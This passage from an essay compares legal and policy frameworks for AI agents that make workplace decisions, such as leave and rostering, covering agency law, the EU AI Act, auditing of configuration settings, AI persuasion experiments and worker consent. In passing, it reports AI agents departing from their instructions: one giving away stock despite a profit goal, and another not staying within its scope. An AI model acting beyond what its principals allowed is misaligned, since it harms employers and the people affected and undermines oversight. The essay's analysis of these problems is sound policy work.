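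An AI agent's loyalty to an employer can also harm the workers it manages. A perfectly loyal rostering agent might give each shop assistant the least convenient hours she would accept without resigning. Agency law protects principals from their agents and protects outsiders who deal with those agents, but it does much less for the people an agent manages. Kolt therefore wants AI agents to serve wider social interests as well as their users' interests. He also wants more visibility into how they operate, and rules that divide liability among those who design, operate and use them.

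Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI without claiming that it applies directly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, states that "at present" a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency is least useful where AI causes the hardest problems. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so treating an AI system as an agent could help a company escape responsibility.

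The delegated-power view faces this problem too. Suppose the leave agent breaches its grant by cancelling leave that a manager has already approved, and the employee loses the price of her flight. She could probably rely on apparent authority, because the cancellation reached her through the official staff app. But the person an agent removed from the gym's waiting list had not relied on anyone's apparent authority. To protect both, the limits in a grant should restrict what the system may do without reducing what the delegator must answer for. Otherwise, the delegator could write a very narrow grant and disown every harmful decision as unauthorised.

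Scholars still disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI at all. Kolt mentions a compromise in which the case for applying it gets stronger as the system becomes more autonomous. This would make the law harder to predict, since an employee might have to argue about how autonomous the leave agent was before anyone considered her flight.

### Regulating by risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could cause. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems. The high-risk tier includes credit scoring and many employment tools. According to National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the employment category covers recruitment, promotion, termination, performance monitoring, and allocating tasks based on behaviour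 or personal traits. Exceptions include tools that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a human has already completed.

A system can be high-risk even if it only advises. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidance, classification depends mainly on how much a system actually influences employment decisions. A system may still be high-risk even if a human formally approves its output. A system that recommended a dismissal, as Luna did, could therefore be covered in the EU even though the employer was free to refuse. Regulators can also require tests before anyone is harmed, whereas an appeal comes afterwards.

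Employers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026 until an amending regulation postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for employment and credit systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. So an employer could start using a rostering system in November 2027 and avoid the requirements until the developer redesigned it. This exemption might be short-lived if the system's model changes often.

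Sorting systems by risk misses some binding decisions. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs rather than simply applying rules that someone wrote, so a spreadsheet that filters applicants by years of experience does not count. Robodebt's averaging probably would not have counted either, although the government enforced the resulting debts. Most purchases also fall outside the high-risk tier, so a company could let an agent spend its money without meeting that tier's requirements.

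The delegated-power view also does little for an applicant whom a biased ranking tool places last, if the manager looks through the whole list and is free to ignore the order. The ranking does not bind the manager, but the applicant may still lose an interview because of it. A regulator with a small staff would have to choose between checking influential tools like this one and checking binding systems with less serious effects, and it could not settle that choice by counting binding decisions.

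### The people who set the permissions

Calling an AI system a delegate may draw attention away from the people who control it. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, starts from Weber's distinction between the formal right to command and the likelihood that people will obey. Human staff tend to create a gap between the two. An AI agent, Shariff argues, has no ambition of its own, which makes it "a perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, its permissions and the data it uses to check its authority. The agent moves organisational power to these people, who may be engineers, purchasing staff or a vendor whose default settings nobody changed.

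The operations director could sign the leave agent's grant while a technician enters the minimum number of staff for each shop. If the technician raises the minimum from three to four in a shop with six employees, only two can be away at once instead of three. That makes the leave policy a third less generous, perhaps without the director noticing.

Shariff would have companies record who controls each of these settings and have an independent body, such as a board's risk committee, audit them, so that the technology chief who benefits from the arrangement is not the only one to review it. Companies could also sample past decisions and compare the documented decision-maker with the person who actually made each one. Shariff acknowledges that nobody has tested this method. It may be hard to apply, because approval logs alone do not show who really decided.

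The delegated-power view is compatible with most of this. A grant can name who may change the settings and define each change as a use of delegated power. The technician would then need permission to set the staffing minimum, and the director would have to answer for it.

The views differ on whether the people who configure a system hold all the power. Shariff assumes that an agent pursues the objective those people give it. But Claudius gave away stock despite instructions to make a profit, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its scope. Even a system that follows its settings may have to choose between two employees who both want Christmas off when the settings favour neither. Auditing the settings would not give the employee who loses a reason, so she would still need a way to challenge the decision itself.

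### Persuasion without command

An organisation could follow every rule for binding decisions and still let an AI adviser determine most of what its managers do. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this possibility deserves attention. Researchers from the University of Oxford, two other universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

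In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
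|---|---|---|
| **132 ordinary people** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **87 top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **56 elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **19 professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Afterwards 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

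The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to messages about as long and as slow as theirs. Normally it wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. This suggests the AI won largely by supplying more information, though the limit also slowed its replies.

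In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither still had a detectable effect on donations. This fading matters a great deal for a political campaign months before an election, but less for a manager who has to decide on a dismissal that afternoon, because the employee does not get the job back when the effect on the manager's opinion fades.

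The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, mostly about politics. A manager knows the employee and has more at stake, so the effect in an office could be much smaller. But Lazar points out that a slight influence on each of many people can add up to considerable power. Suppose 10,000 managers each face a borderline dismissal, and half would go ahead. If an adviser raises that share to 55 per cent, another 500 people lose their jobs, although every manager was free to reject the advice.

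Those 500 people can at least appeal against their managers' decisions, and the managers cannot defend themselves by blaming the software. But a grant of power and a right of appeal would do little about the advice itself. Limiting the length of recommendations and requiring a source for each factual claim might help more. Shorter advice may not be harmless, though, since the slowed AI in the experiments was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. The organisation would also have to check accuracy itself, because readers are bad at spotting false claims.

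It is still debatable whether an organisation should have to authorise a persuasive adviser as formally as a system that gives orders. The case for doing so is strongest when the adviser also chooses which options a manager sees.

### Power that workers never delegated

A grant of authority can be made correctly and still pass on power that nobody should have had. The company's owners gave the board authority over leave, and the board gave it to the operations director. The employees are not part of this chain, even though the decisions are about their time.

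The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops the underlying argument in *Private Government* (2017). She says a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and calls it private when those who must obey have no say in how it is run. By this definition, many workplaces are private governments. In much of the United States, an employer can even dismiss employees for things they say or do outside work.

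Anderson disputes the usual answer that workers consent when they take a job and can leave if they dislike the rules. She argues that a right to leave does not make a ruler accountable, since Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also points out that most workers do not negotiate the employer's authority, because the law supplies it as part of the employment relationship. She accepts that firms need managers who can give orders, but objects to how far those orders reach and how little say workers have over them.

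Supporters of delegated power can reply that they never claimed granting power makes it legitimate. They can add that reasons, limits and appeals make an employer's power less arbitrary, and Anderson favours legal limits of this kind. An employee who can contest a refusal is better off than one who cannot, even if both work for a company Anderson would criticise.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because software can extend an employer's power without giving it any new legal right. A supervisor may overlook a five-minute delay or forget to enforce an unpopular rule. A system that records every minute and docks pay automatically removes that leniency. The company already had the right to enforce the rule, so a reviewer who checked the grant of power would find nothing wrong, yet employees would have less freedom than before.

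Anderson proposes giving workers a voice, and she looks to German co-determination, under which employees of large companies elect some members of the supervisory board. A company could similarly require elected staff representatives to approve the limits of any grant of power to an AI system. Employers may object that this would slow down every change and give staff a veto over ordinary management. That objection is weaker when the system controls pay or hours.

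The argument applies differently to governments. Australian voters elect the parliament that authorises the aged-care tool, so the older people it classifies have some indirect say, whereas shop staff have no comparable vote.

### One refusal under different views

An organisation can follow several of these approaches at once. It can compensate customers its software misleads, test high-risk systems before using them, audit whoever changes the settings, and give staff representatives a say in the authority the system is granted. Agency law helps interpret unclear instructions, provided the organisation cannot use the limits of that authority as a defence.

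The views still lead to different results in individual cases. Suppose the leave agent refuses an employee time off for her sister's wedding because the technician entered a staffing minimum of four when company policy was three.

| View | What the employee gets |
|---|---|
| **Tool** | Compensation, if she has a legal claim such as breach of contract |
| **Agency law** | Probably nothing, since deciding on leave was within the agent's authority |
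| **Risk regulation** | Safeguards only if the system counts as high-risk, which is uncertain for leave |
| **Configurer** | A corrected setting, possibly after the wedding |
| **Influence** | Nothing, since the agent did not have to persuade anyone |
| **Consent** | A say in the staffing minimum, through elected representatives |
| **Delegated power** | The reason for the refusal, and an appeal decided before the wedding |

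The delegated-power view does best here, partly because its safeguards were designed for such decisions. It does less well if the company changes the agent's setting from "decide" to "recommend" and a shop manager, who is free to disagree, accepts the same wrong refusal. The manager has then made the binding decision, and the agent no longer needs a grant of power. Under the EU's approach, the change would not necessarily reduce the company's duties, because a recommendation can influence the manager just as much. The technician made the same mistake in both versions, so an audit of the settings would be equally useful.

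The consent objection leads to a different answer if there was no mistake. Suppose the operations director deliberately chose a minimum of four, and the agent applied it correctly. The employee would get an accurate reason and a prompt appeal, but she would lose the appeal. On Anderson's argument, she could still object that the staff had no say in the number. If their representatives had agreed to it, she would still miss the wedding, but she and her colleagues would have had some part in making the rule.
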